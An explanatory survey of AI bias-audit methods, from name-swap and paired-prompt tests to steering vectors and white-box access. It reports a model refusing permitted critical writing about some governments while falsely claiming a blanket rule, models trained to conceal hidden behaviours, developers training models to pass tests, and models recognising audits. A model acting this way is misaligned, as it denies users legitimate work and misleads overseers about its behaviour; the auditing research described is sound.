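The grader then gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. OpenAI reports that the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The grading is strict enough that even OpenAI's own reference answers don't score zero. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

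That last result is hard to interpret because the questions aren't mirror images. The mildly liberal question about the border is why conservatives oppose immigrants who cross it, while the mildly conservative one is what an open border would cost. If a model does worse on one, the cause could be the question's slant or its subject. This is less of a problem when the same request is reversed, as in Anthropic's test.

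OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, but in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that 5.75% of US conversations with its own chat product touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

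The AI news site The Decoder notes that OpenAI developed the test mainly for English and the United States, and that it reflects the company's internal definitions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose the standard and graded its own product. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. OpenAI's scores are from 2025 and cover models the company has since replaced. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, refers readers to the 2025 test without giving a new score.

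### Names swapped into fixed text

Elbouanani and colleagues give a model a sentence that determines the right answer and change only the name in it, so they don't have to define a neutral political answer. In one sentence, a country publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims fail when partners try to verify them. The model must label the country credible or not credible. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any systematic difference between their labels comes from the name.

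One audit used 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and a list of countries and territories. Each group had four tasks, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. Sixteen models labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions. These combinations come to about 1.9 billion data points.

The score uses the probability that the model gives each label, rather than just the label it picks. Each label has a weight, positive for a desirable outcome and negative for an undesirable one:

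score = sum of (weight × probability) over all labels

bias = (score − average score of all names in that sentence) / standard deviation of those scores

Suppose "credible" has a weight of +1 and "not credible" a weight of −1. If a model gives "credible" a probability of 10% for Sweden and 4% for Algeria, their scores are −0.80 and −0.92. If the average for all countries is −0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then Sweden's bias is +1.5 and Algeria's is −1.5. Elbouanani and colleagues average these figures over all sentences, then over the tasks.

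In this invented example, the model would correctly label both countries "not credible". Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in probability look large, so the bias score measures a tendency rather than how often the model gets a label wrong. The auditor must also see the probabilities, which requires more than black-box access. Elbouanani and colleagues tested only models with published weights, because running so many prompts through commercial APIs would have been too expensive and hard to reproduce.

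A model may treat synthetic text, written by a model, differently from real text. Elbouanani and colleagues tested this by taking real news articles, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements, and replacing the names in them with a placeholder. They then calculated each name's bias score on the real text and on matching synthetic text. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that synthetic text reproduces which names do well or badly, but it is less clear whether it reproduces the size of the bias, which a correlation doesn't measure. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues such as gender, which may have made the real and synthetic text more alike.

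Right-wing and far-right politicians had an average bias of −0.052, compared with +0.040 for politicians from the centre to the left. Individual scores ranged from −0.87 for Donald Trump to +0.55 for former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Prompts in Russian or Chinese produced smaller biases than prompts in English, but mostly in the same direction.

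An overall score can hide differences between tasks. Israel averaged +0.149 on three of the tasks but −0.427 when the model had to detect breaches of international law. Far-right politicians scored slightly higher than others on leadership but lower on most other measures.

The main objection is that a name carries information. A model trained on text about North Korea's record will reasonably treat its promises as less credible. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect such knowledge, but argue that it shouldn't matter when the sentence already contains the evidence. This argument is convincing when the sentence clearly settles the label, but less so when it is ambiguous. The audit also covers only labelling tasks, so it doesn't test whether a model would write a worse speech for a right-wing politician.

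### The Washington Post's test of chatbots

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked chatbots political questions and classified each answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. It classed 80% of GPT-5.5's answers as left-leaning only. It classed 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers the same way, and the other 57% presented both sides, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

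The result for Arya could mean that a left-wing slant is very hard to remove, or that the test itself tilts left. A critic who repeated the test on two of the models found good evidence for the second explanation. The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. Some questions also had a "right-leaning" answer that few conservatives hold, such as that the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The critic removed these features one after another:

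| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The critic got results close to the Post's when using the Post's original instructions, so the Post doesn't seem to have miscounted.

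But a model that always lists both sides' arguments and then always recommends the left-wing policy would look perfectly balanced by the Post's measure. When the critic had other language models grade the answers in the last row for any preference, they rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's as leaning at least somewhat left. The Post exaggerated how one-sided these chatbots are in ordinary use, but GPT-5.5 probably does lean left on American issues.

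### Criticism of restrictive governments

National slant has had less attention than slant towards the American left or right. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tests whether models criticise some governments less readily than others. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds it through a trust, and one of the ten models audited was Meta's, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

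The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts for each target: two for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involving violence. It ran each prompt five times on each of ten models, making 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 succeeded.

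Scoring was simpler than in the other political audits because it mainly measured whether the model had refused. A grader model labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390 answers. Flyers and poems that didn't criticise their target also counted as refusals.

On average, models refused to write critical material in 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The Board also reports an odds ratio of 8.63, where odds are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of compliance. The raw percentages give a ratio of only about 3.2. The Board's figure is higher because its statistical model estimates the effect for a given language model and target, instead of mixing language models that never refuse with ones that often do. The estimate is imprecise because the sample has only ten places,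 and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.75 to 27.1.

The models differed greatly:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | +26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | +28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | +29 |
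| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | +43 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes claimed, falsely, that it doesn't write such material about any political leader. The same model scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic's test is mainly about American politics and used different instructions, but a good score on one kind of slant is little evidence about the other.

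It is less clear that speech laws explain the gap. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Protesting is also more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, so a model might refuse for the user's safety. Some opinion answers fit this possibility. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the refusals censorship, but the Board says it can't determine their cause.

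The Board tested models through two cloud providers' APIs, with the providers' extra content filters switched off. It says it didn't simulate what chatbot users would experience, but ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents the results as the behaviour of "Anthropic's chatbot".

All the Board's prompts were in English and came from Australia. The same news story describes a study by researchers at American universities, published in *Nature* in May, that varied the language of the prompts. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

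## What can outputs alone establish, and what needs the weights?

The Oversight Board couldn't determine why Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less willing to criticise restrictive governments, and black-box audits often can't explain the behaviour they find. Outputs can show that a gap exists on the tested prompts, how large it is and, with paired prompts, which detail of the prompt caused it. They reveal much less about untested prompts or how the model came to behave as it does.

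| Claim | Are outputs enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats two groups differently on the tested prompts | Yes | |
| The gap is about 3 points for inputs of this kind | Yes, if the test inputs resemble the real ones | Data on real use |
| The name caused the gap | Yes, if only the name changed and the auditor allowed for random variation | |
| No gap exists on untested inputs | No | Weights help the search but rarely give a guarantee |
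| Training data or later tuning caused the gap | No | Training records, earlier versions of the model |
| A hidden instruction or a filter caused the gap | Rarely | Permission to switch it off |

*P2NIA* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving audits, proves that an auditor's error can be as large as the statistical distance between the test inputs and the real ones. Suppose a model treats men and women equally unless a résumé mentions a career break, in which case it accepts every man and rejects every woman. If 20% of real applicants mention a break but none of the test résumés do, the auditor will measure a gap of zero when the real one is 20 points. The theorem describes the worst case, and few models would be this extreme, but auditors who find no bias should always say that the finding applies only to inputs like the ones they tested.

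Auditors also have a hard time finding the cause of a gap from outputs, because a filter that blocks some answers can look the same as a model that refuses. The weights don't settle this either, since a filter is usually separate software and the weights contain no record of which training stage produced a habit. Auditors often need control over the system more than access to its weights. For example, Anthropic could tell that its chat instructions affect even-handedness because it could run Claude with and without them.

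Development records can sometimes point directly to a cause. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have questioned that weighting much earlier.

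### The dispute over access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. They point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses bias the result. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

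Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples. With white-box access, the auditor could train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, the model would have nothing to base different treatment on, which would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of similar answers.

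This argument is sound, but a bias auditor will rarely get that reassuring result. In the Texas hiring audit, most models could state an applicant's race and sex from the application, so their activations must have contained that information. Finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it in a decision.

Cen and Alur, who consider black-box access the necessary minimum, stress that it lets an auditor test a model before release and in situations that haven't happened yet. They also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, with a presumption that the evidence must overturn. The auditor has to demonstrate a gap if the law presumes that the model complies, while the developer has to demonstrate that any gap is acceptably small if the law presumes that it doesn't. They argue that once the presumption and the tolerable error rate are set, statistics can determine how much more access the auditor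 needs.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur concede that auditors may need token probabilities or other information. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and their main demand is that auditors disclose what access they had. The papers disagree mainly about how often the extra access is worth having. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, since an audit that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues think white-box audits are better at finding problems, even in systems the public will only ever use as black boxes.

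Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or inviting them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

### How much have the weights helped in practice?

Researchers can test this by training a model to have a known hidden behaviour and giving auditors different tools to find it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to use a secret rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, year and eight other details. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An auditing program saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

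| What the auditing program had | Truthful explanations | No trained explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching (white-box) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching traces an answer back through the model's computation to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. It helped whether or not the model's explanations were true, but most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. The advantage was about 10 points when the program had only three decisions to work from, and it shrank as the number grew. It may therefore be smaller in bias audits, which often involve thousands of decisions.

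In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 larger models not to confess hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An investigating model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied openings and had the target model continue them as plain text. White-box tools did worse than the plain-text tool, though some beat chatting alone on models that were easier to audit. One white-box tool, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues class the plain-text tool as black-box, but it needs control over the chat formatting, which a commercial API may not allow.

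In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three demographic biases in medical models: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. All three of their white-box tools helped an auditing model discover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditing model worse at discovering the age bias.

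These experiments don't show that the weights are useless, because training in a secret behaviour can damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, one white-box tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. The experiments also measure how well an auditor can discover an unknown behaviour, but an auditor who already suspects that gender affects loan decisions can test that with paired prompts.

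### Changing gender inside the model

Even when the auditor knows what to look for, a paired-prompt test may miss a bias because the prompts signal gender too weakly. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, avoid this by changing the model's internal representation of gender or race instead of the prompt.

A model processes text in successive stages called layers, and at each layer its activations form a long list of numbers. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept like gender may correspond to a direction in that space, so that text about women lies further along it than text about men. A steering vector is an arrow in that direction. To find the one for gender, Cyberey and colleagues take these steps:

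1. Collect sentences that contain gendered words, traits and stereotypes.
2. Score each sentence by the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to "female" and "male" after reading it. The score therefore reflects the model's own associations, without human labels.
3. Record the activations for each sentence and subtract the average for neutral sentences.
4. Average the results for the feminine sentences and for the masculine ones, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores, and subtract one average from the other.
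5. Do this for every layer, then use a separate set of sentences to choose the best layer and scale the vector, so that −1 and +1 match the ends of the model's normal range.

The auditor then gives the model a task, such as judging whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk, with the applicant's gender marked "unknown". At the chosen layer, the auditor removes any gender signal that is already there and adds a chosen amount, λ:

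new activations = activations − existing gender component + λ × steering vector

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, (3, 7), and the neutral average is (1, 5). Gender lies along the first number, with a steering vector of (4, 0). The gender component is 3 − 1 = 2, and removing it gives (1, 7). Steering with λ = −0.5 then adds (−2, 0), which gives (−1, 7). The second number, which might represent the applicant's savings, stays the same.

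Cyberey and colleagues repeat this with λ from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the model's answers. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. A score of −5 for bad credit means the probability of a "bad" rating falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of λ, so the total change over the full range of two units would be about 10 points. The score is therefore hard to compare with an ordinary gap between two prompts, even though both are in percentage points.

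They applied this to open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one specialised in law and others in finance and medicine. On university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point with both methods, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The methods disagreed on credit and criminal convictions.

### Does an internal push predict unequal treatment?

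A model might react strongly to an intervention that would never occur in a real application. The credit task is the best check for this. Cyberey and colleagues took 1,000 applicant profiles and added first names from US birth records instead of stating the gender. In the table, a negative number means women get fewer "bad" ratings than men. The names in the third column each belong almost entirely to one sex.

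| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama-3.1, the stated-gender test suggested almost no bias, while the names test produced a gap nearly as large as the steering score. For Fin-Llama3, steering correctly predicted the direction of the result in the names test, while the stated-gender test had pointed the other way. These results are good evidence that steering detects something that affects real outputs.

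But it also shows that better prompts could find most of the bias without the weights. The auditors' original test was weak. The large gaps appear only with names that only one sex uses. When Cyberey and colleagues included every name that belongs at least 90% to one sex, Llama-3.1's gap shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Applicants in general would probably face a gap closer to the smaller figure. Names that only one sex uses may also differ in the age or ethnicity they suggest, which could account for part of the larger gap.

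Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering disturbs other information in the profile. They calculated how much of the variation in the model's answers each item explains on its own. Credit history, for example, explained 33% of the variation for Llama-3.1 before steering and 34% after. Steering changed no leading item's share by more than one percentage point, whereas adding names changed one item's share by seven. Steering therefore seems to change gender without much effect on how the model uses the rest of the profile.

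The evidence on convictions is weaker. The models decided a case in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Cyberey and colleagues compared this with prompts that stated the defendant's race and with two steering vectors, one from dialect samples and one from texts in which people wrote as members of a particular race. Positive numbers mean more convictions of Black defendants.

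| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Saul-7B has the most striking result, a steering score of nearly 20 points, compared with a gap of 3 when only the dialect changed. But the other steering vector gives a score below 5, and when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants almost 15 points less often. Across the four models, seven of the eight results from changed prompts are in the opposite direction to the steering results.

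Cyberey and colleagues treat the conflict between the two kinds of prompt as a weakness of black-box testing, and note that both steering vectors at least agree on the direction. That agreement is reassuring about the measurement, but it doesn't show which result would hold in a courtroom. If a model is more cautious when a prompt states race, that caution is also part of its actual behavior. No test with ordinary text has confirmed the steering results for convictions.

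The method also assumes that a single direction can represent gender or race, and it doesn't identify which words in an application cause the model's reaction. A high sensitivity score is best used as a reason to look for realistic inputs that produce the same gap. Only those inputs can show that people would be treated unequally.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs return token probabilities, which can reveal a gap between two candidates who both get a "yes", such as those at 0.95 and 0.70 in the earlier example. If an employer's software ranks candidates by probability, that gap could keep the lower-scoring candidate from getting an interview. If the software uses only the "yes", the gap doesn't affect these two, but a similar one might change the answer to "no" for a candidate closer to the borderline.

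When an API hides the probabilities, an auditor can sometimes still get at them. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use a setting called logit bias, which some APIs offer. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, then

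probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of "yes" − score of "no")).

The logit bias setting lets the auditor add a number to the score of "yes". To test whether the probability of "yes" is at least 0.8, the auditor subtracts ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39, from that score. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model then answers "yes" only when the original probability was 0.8 or higher. The candidate at 0.95 still gets a "yes", and the one at 0.70 gets a "no".

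An auditor could find each probability almost exactly by repeating this with different thresholds, but that takes many queries. Plaud and colleagues show that one query per item is enough for some purposes. They use it to check calibration, which means whether events to which a model assigns an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. They don't test for demographic bias.

The same idea still works for paired prompts if the auditor picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each pair and uses it for both prompts. The answers then differ only if the threshold falls between the two probabilities, which happens 25% of the time for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70. Over many pairs, the usual formula (b − c) / number of pairs gives the average difference in probability.

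Sharing the threshold keeps the noise low. If the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.90, the answers differ in 2% of pairs. With ordinary random sampling, they would differ in about 16%, mostly by chance.

The error bound shrinks more slowly with added data when an auditor sees one yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. In Plaud and colleagues' calibration test, ten times as much data reduces the bound on the squared error by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 4.6 when the probabilities are visible. The method also fails if the model can give a third answer. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final "yes" depends on what it has just written, so a single reading may be a poor measure of the model's overall tendency.

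### Does longer reasoning mean more bias?

When a model reasons before it answers, an auditor may be able to count its reasoning tokens even if the provider hides the text. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026) uses this count as a measure of bias. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People tend to be slower when they must pair groups with qualities that go against a stereotype.

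In the version for models, each prompt lists words for two groups, such as men and women, and two categories, such as career and family. It then gives a sorting rule, which either fits the stereotype ("always categorize men as related to career") or reverses it, and asks the model to sort one word, such as "Steve". Lee and Lai used ten such tests, with 20 wordings of the question, on five models. They sent 12,920 prompts to each of the three models they reached through an API.

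OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, mostly followed the same pattern. OpenAI's API reported o3-mini's token counts only in multiples of 64, but this affected both kinds of rule equally and can't explain a difference of this size.

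Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype. It also refused 21% of the prompts, mostly ones that fitted the stereotype, while o3-mini refused 6%, mostly ones that went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because refusals involved much longer reasoning. They suspect that safety training explains Claude's results. Claude also named the test in about 16% of the responses they analysed.

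A longer reasoning trace shows that the model did more computation before it answered, but not that it treats anyone worse. The prompt fixes the correct answer, so a model that assigns Steve to "family" after a long trace has followed the rule just as well as one that did so immediately. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. That effect can't be prejudice against a social group, so the test at least partly measures how unusual a rule is.

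*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. It found that, on general tasks, models reason for longer when their first guess conflicts with their later reasoning. If the same is true on bias tests, extra tokens may mean that a model first guessed a stereotyped answer and then rejected it, which is what an auditor would want.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading by examining the answers themselves. In its test, a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. The score adds the shares of stereotyped choices in the two word categories and subtracts 1, so zero means no overall tendency. If a model assigns seven of eight career words to men and six of eight family words to women, it scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Turning on reasoning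 lowered some models' scores. A model's token count could therefore suggest more bias even when its answers show less.

When the provider shows the reasoning, its content is more useful than its length. Wang and colleagues measured how often their medical models' written reasoning openly used the planted bias, for example by giving a patient's race as grounds for a low dose. The black-box auditor was more successful with models that did this more often (correlation 0.79). But reasoning that never mentions race isn't evidence that race had no effect. Explanations can also be false, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the auditing program predicted decisions slightly worse with false explanations than with none. If the reasoning gives a patient's race as grounds for a low dose, an auditor can test that explanation by changing the race and seeing whether the dose changes.

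## Does the verdict depend on how the question is asked?

The format in which a model must answer can change which group an audit finds it to favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested fourteen models on requests for charitable aid. The models slightly favoured claimants from ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time, but placed some of those groups slightly below White claimants when ranking requests side by side.

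If this happens generally, it could explain why hiring audits disagree so often. Lukk points to an earlier audit of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. Both models preferred women when choosing from a group, but assigned them lower salaries than equally qualified men when judging candidates one at a time.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Some gave no reason for the person's trouble, while others mentioned a layoff, a bad choice or drinking. Lukk combined each appeal with four races and two sexes to make 600 requests, in which only the claimant's name suggested race or sex. Survey respondents had rated the 40 names used as about equally competent and hardworking, so a gap between groups is less likely to come from other associations with the names.

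The table compares each group with White claimants. Positive numbers mean better treatment.

| Group | Rating, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.14) | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (+0.02 to +0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (+0.005 to +0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The reversal is statistically clear only for Asian claimants. The penalty is also small, at 0.067 positions, or about one place lost in every fifteen rankings.

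In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among several claimants. Lukk used transparent prompts, in which all the claimants sent the same appeal under different names, and disguised prompts, in which each claimant sent a different appeal. A single disguised prompt can't show whether race mattered, because the appeals differ too. Lukk therefore rotated the names so that, across all the prompts, each race appeared equally often with each appeal and in each position.

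With transparent prompts about race, the median model split the money equally every time. With disguised prompts, it did so 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with identical appeals understate bias, but some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random variation can only raise the average, and a model that always splits the money equally has none.

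### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). They put each of Lukk's 40 names on the same twelve job applications, twelve credit files and twelve emergency cases. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

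Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each combination of the three domains and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, about half of Lukk's 0.090. The plausible range was 0.002 to 0.092, so this result would have been significant if it had been the only one. The advantage was similar in lending (0.045 points) and close to zero in triage (0.003). In the disguised hiring rankings, Black-named and White-named candidates differed by only 0.03 positions (range −0.15 to +0.20).

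Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that their main test would be whether the result for Black job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. They found no reversal, but the plausible range was wide enough to include one as large as Lukk's results implied. Black applicants were also an odd choice for this test, since Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants.

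Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. The results were in the same direction as Lukk's, with a rating advantage for Black claimants and a ranking penalty for Asian claimants, but the ranges for both effects included zero. The two researchers conjecture that something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal.

### When does finding nothing mean something?

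The strength of a finding of no gap depends on the audit's detection floor, the smallest gap it would reliably find given its size and design. Auditors can check this floor by planting a known gap in the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it.

When Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 in their triage rankings, their analysis recovered them as 0.48 and 0.19. It recovered planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with ranges that included zero. The analysis therefore works for large gaps but can't reliably detect one as small as Lukk's 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran also didn't measure whether the models noticed what the names suggested, and planting gaps in the rankings can't show that they did.

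Equivalence tests give stronger evidence. They test whether any gap is smaller than a fixed margin, as Young and Matthews' check on pain ratings did. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as their margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

Their first hiring rankings were too few to rule out a gap of 0.067 positions. After seeing that result, they added 600 groups of four candidates to the original 150. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions, with a standard error (its typical variation from sample to sample) of 0.027. The largest plausible gap is then

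0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 positions.

With a multiplier of 1.645, the test has a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a gap as large as the margin. Because 0.052 is below 0.067, the test rules out a gap of the published size. For hiring ratings, the largest plausible gap was 0.084 points, just under the margin of 0.090.

Vohra and Ravikiran can rule out a rating gap of the published size in all three domains, but a ranking gap only in hiring. Their detection floors for rankings were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the audit could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either domain. The hiring result compares Black and White names, and they don't report an equally precise result for Asian names, the group that Lukk found models penalised.

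### Do models recognise an audit?

A model that recognises a prompt as a test of its fairness (audit recognition) might hide a preference that it would otherwise act on. Lukk offers this as one explanation for the equal splits, but adds that splitting the money equally may simply be the right response to identical appeals.

Vohra and Ravikiran included control groups of four candidates who had the same application and names suggesting the same race and sex, and who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these candidates, just as they tied all candidates with identical applications and names suggesting different races. They never tied candidates whose applications differed in quality. Ties between identical applications therefore don't prove that a model has a hidden racial preference, because the models also tie candidates when race doesn't vary.

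To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. They asked every model to choose from five options, and separately collected answers in the models' own words. The table shows how often the answer was a test of fairness or bias.

| What the model had seen | Five options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
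| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race and sex | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice version was misleading because it listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, which a model could pick even if it would not have thought of it unprompted. The 74% in the last row shows this, since those prompts had no demographic contrast to recognise. The answers in the models' own words suggest that disguising a test works very well, but an auditor with only the multiple-choice figures might conclude that it hardly works.

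But those answers may understate how often models recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran scored them by searching for keywords, and a model's answer may omit information that its activations contain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and the classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Comparing models' recognition rates using a single question is also risky. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question chosen because it works well on one model can do little better than chance on others.

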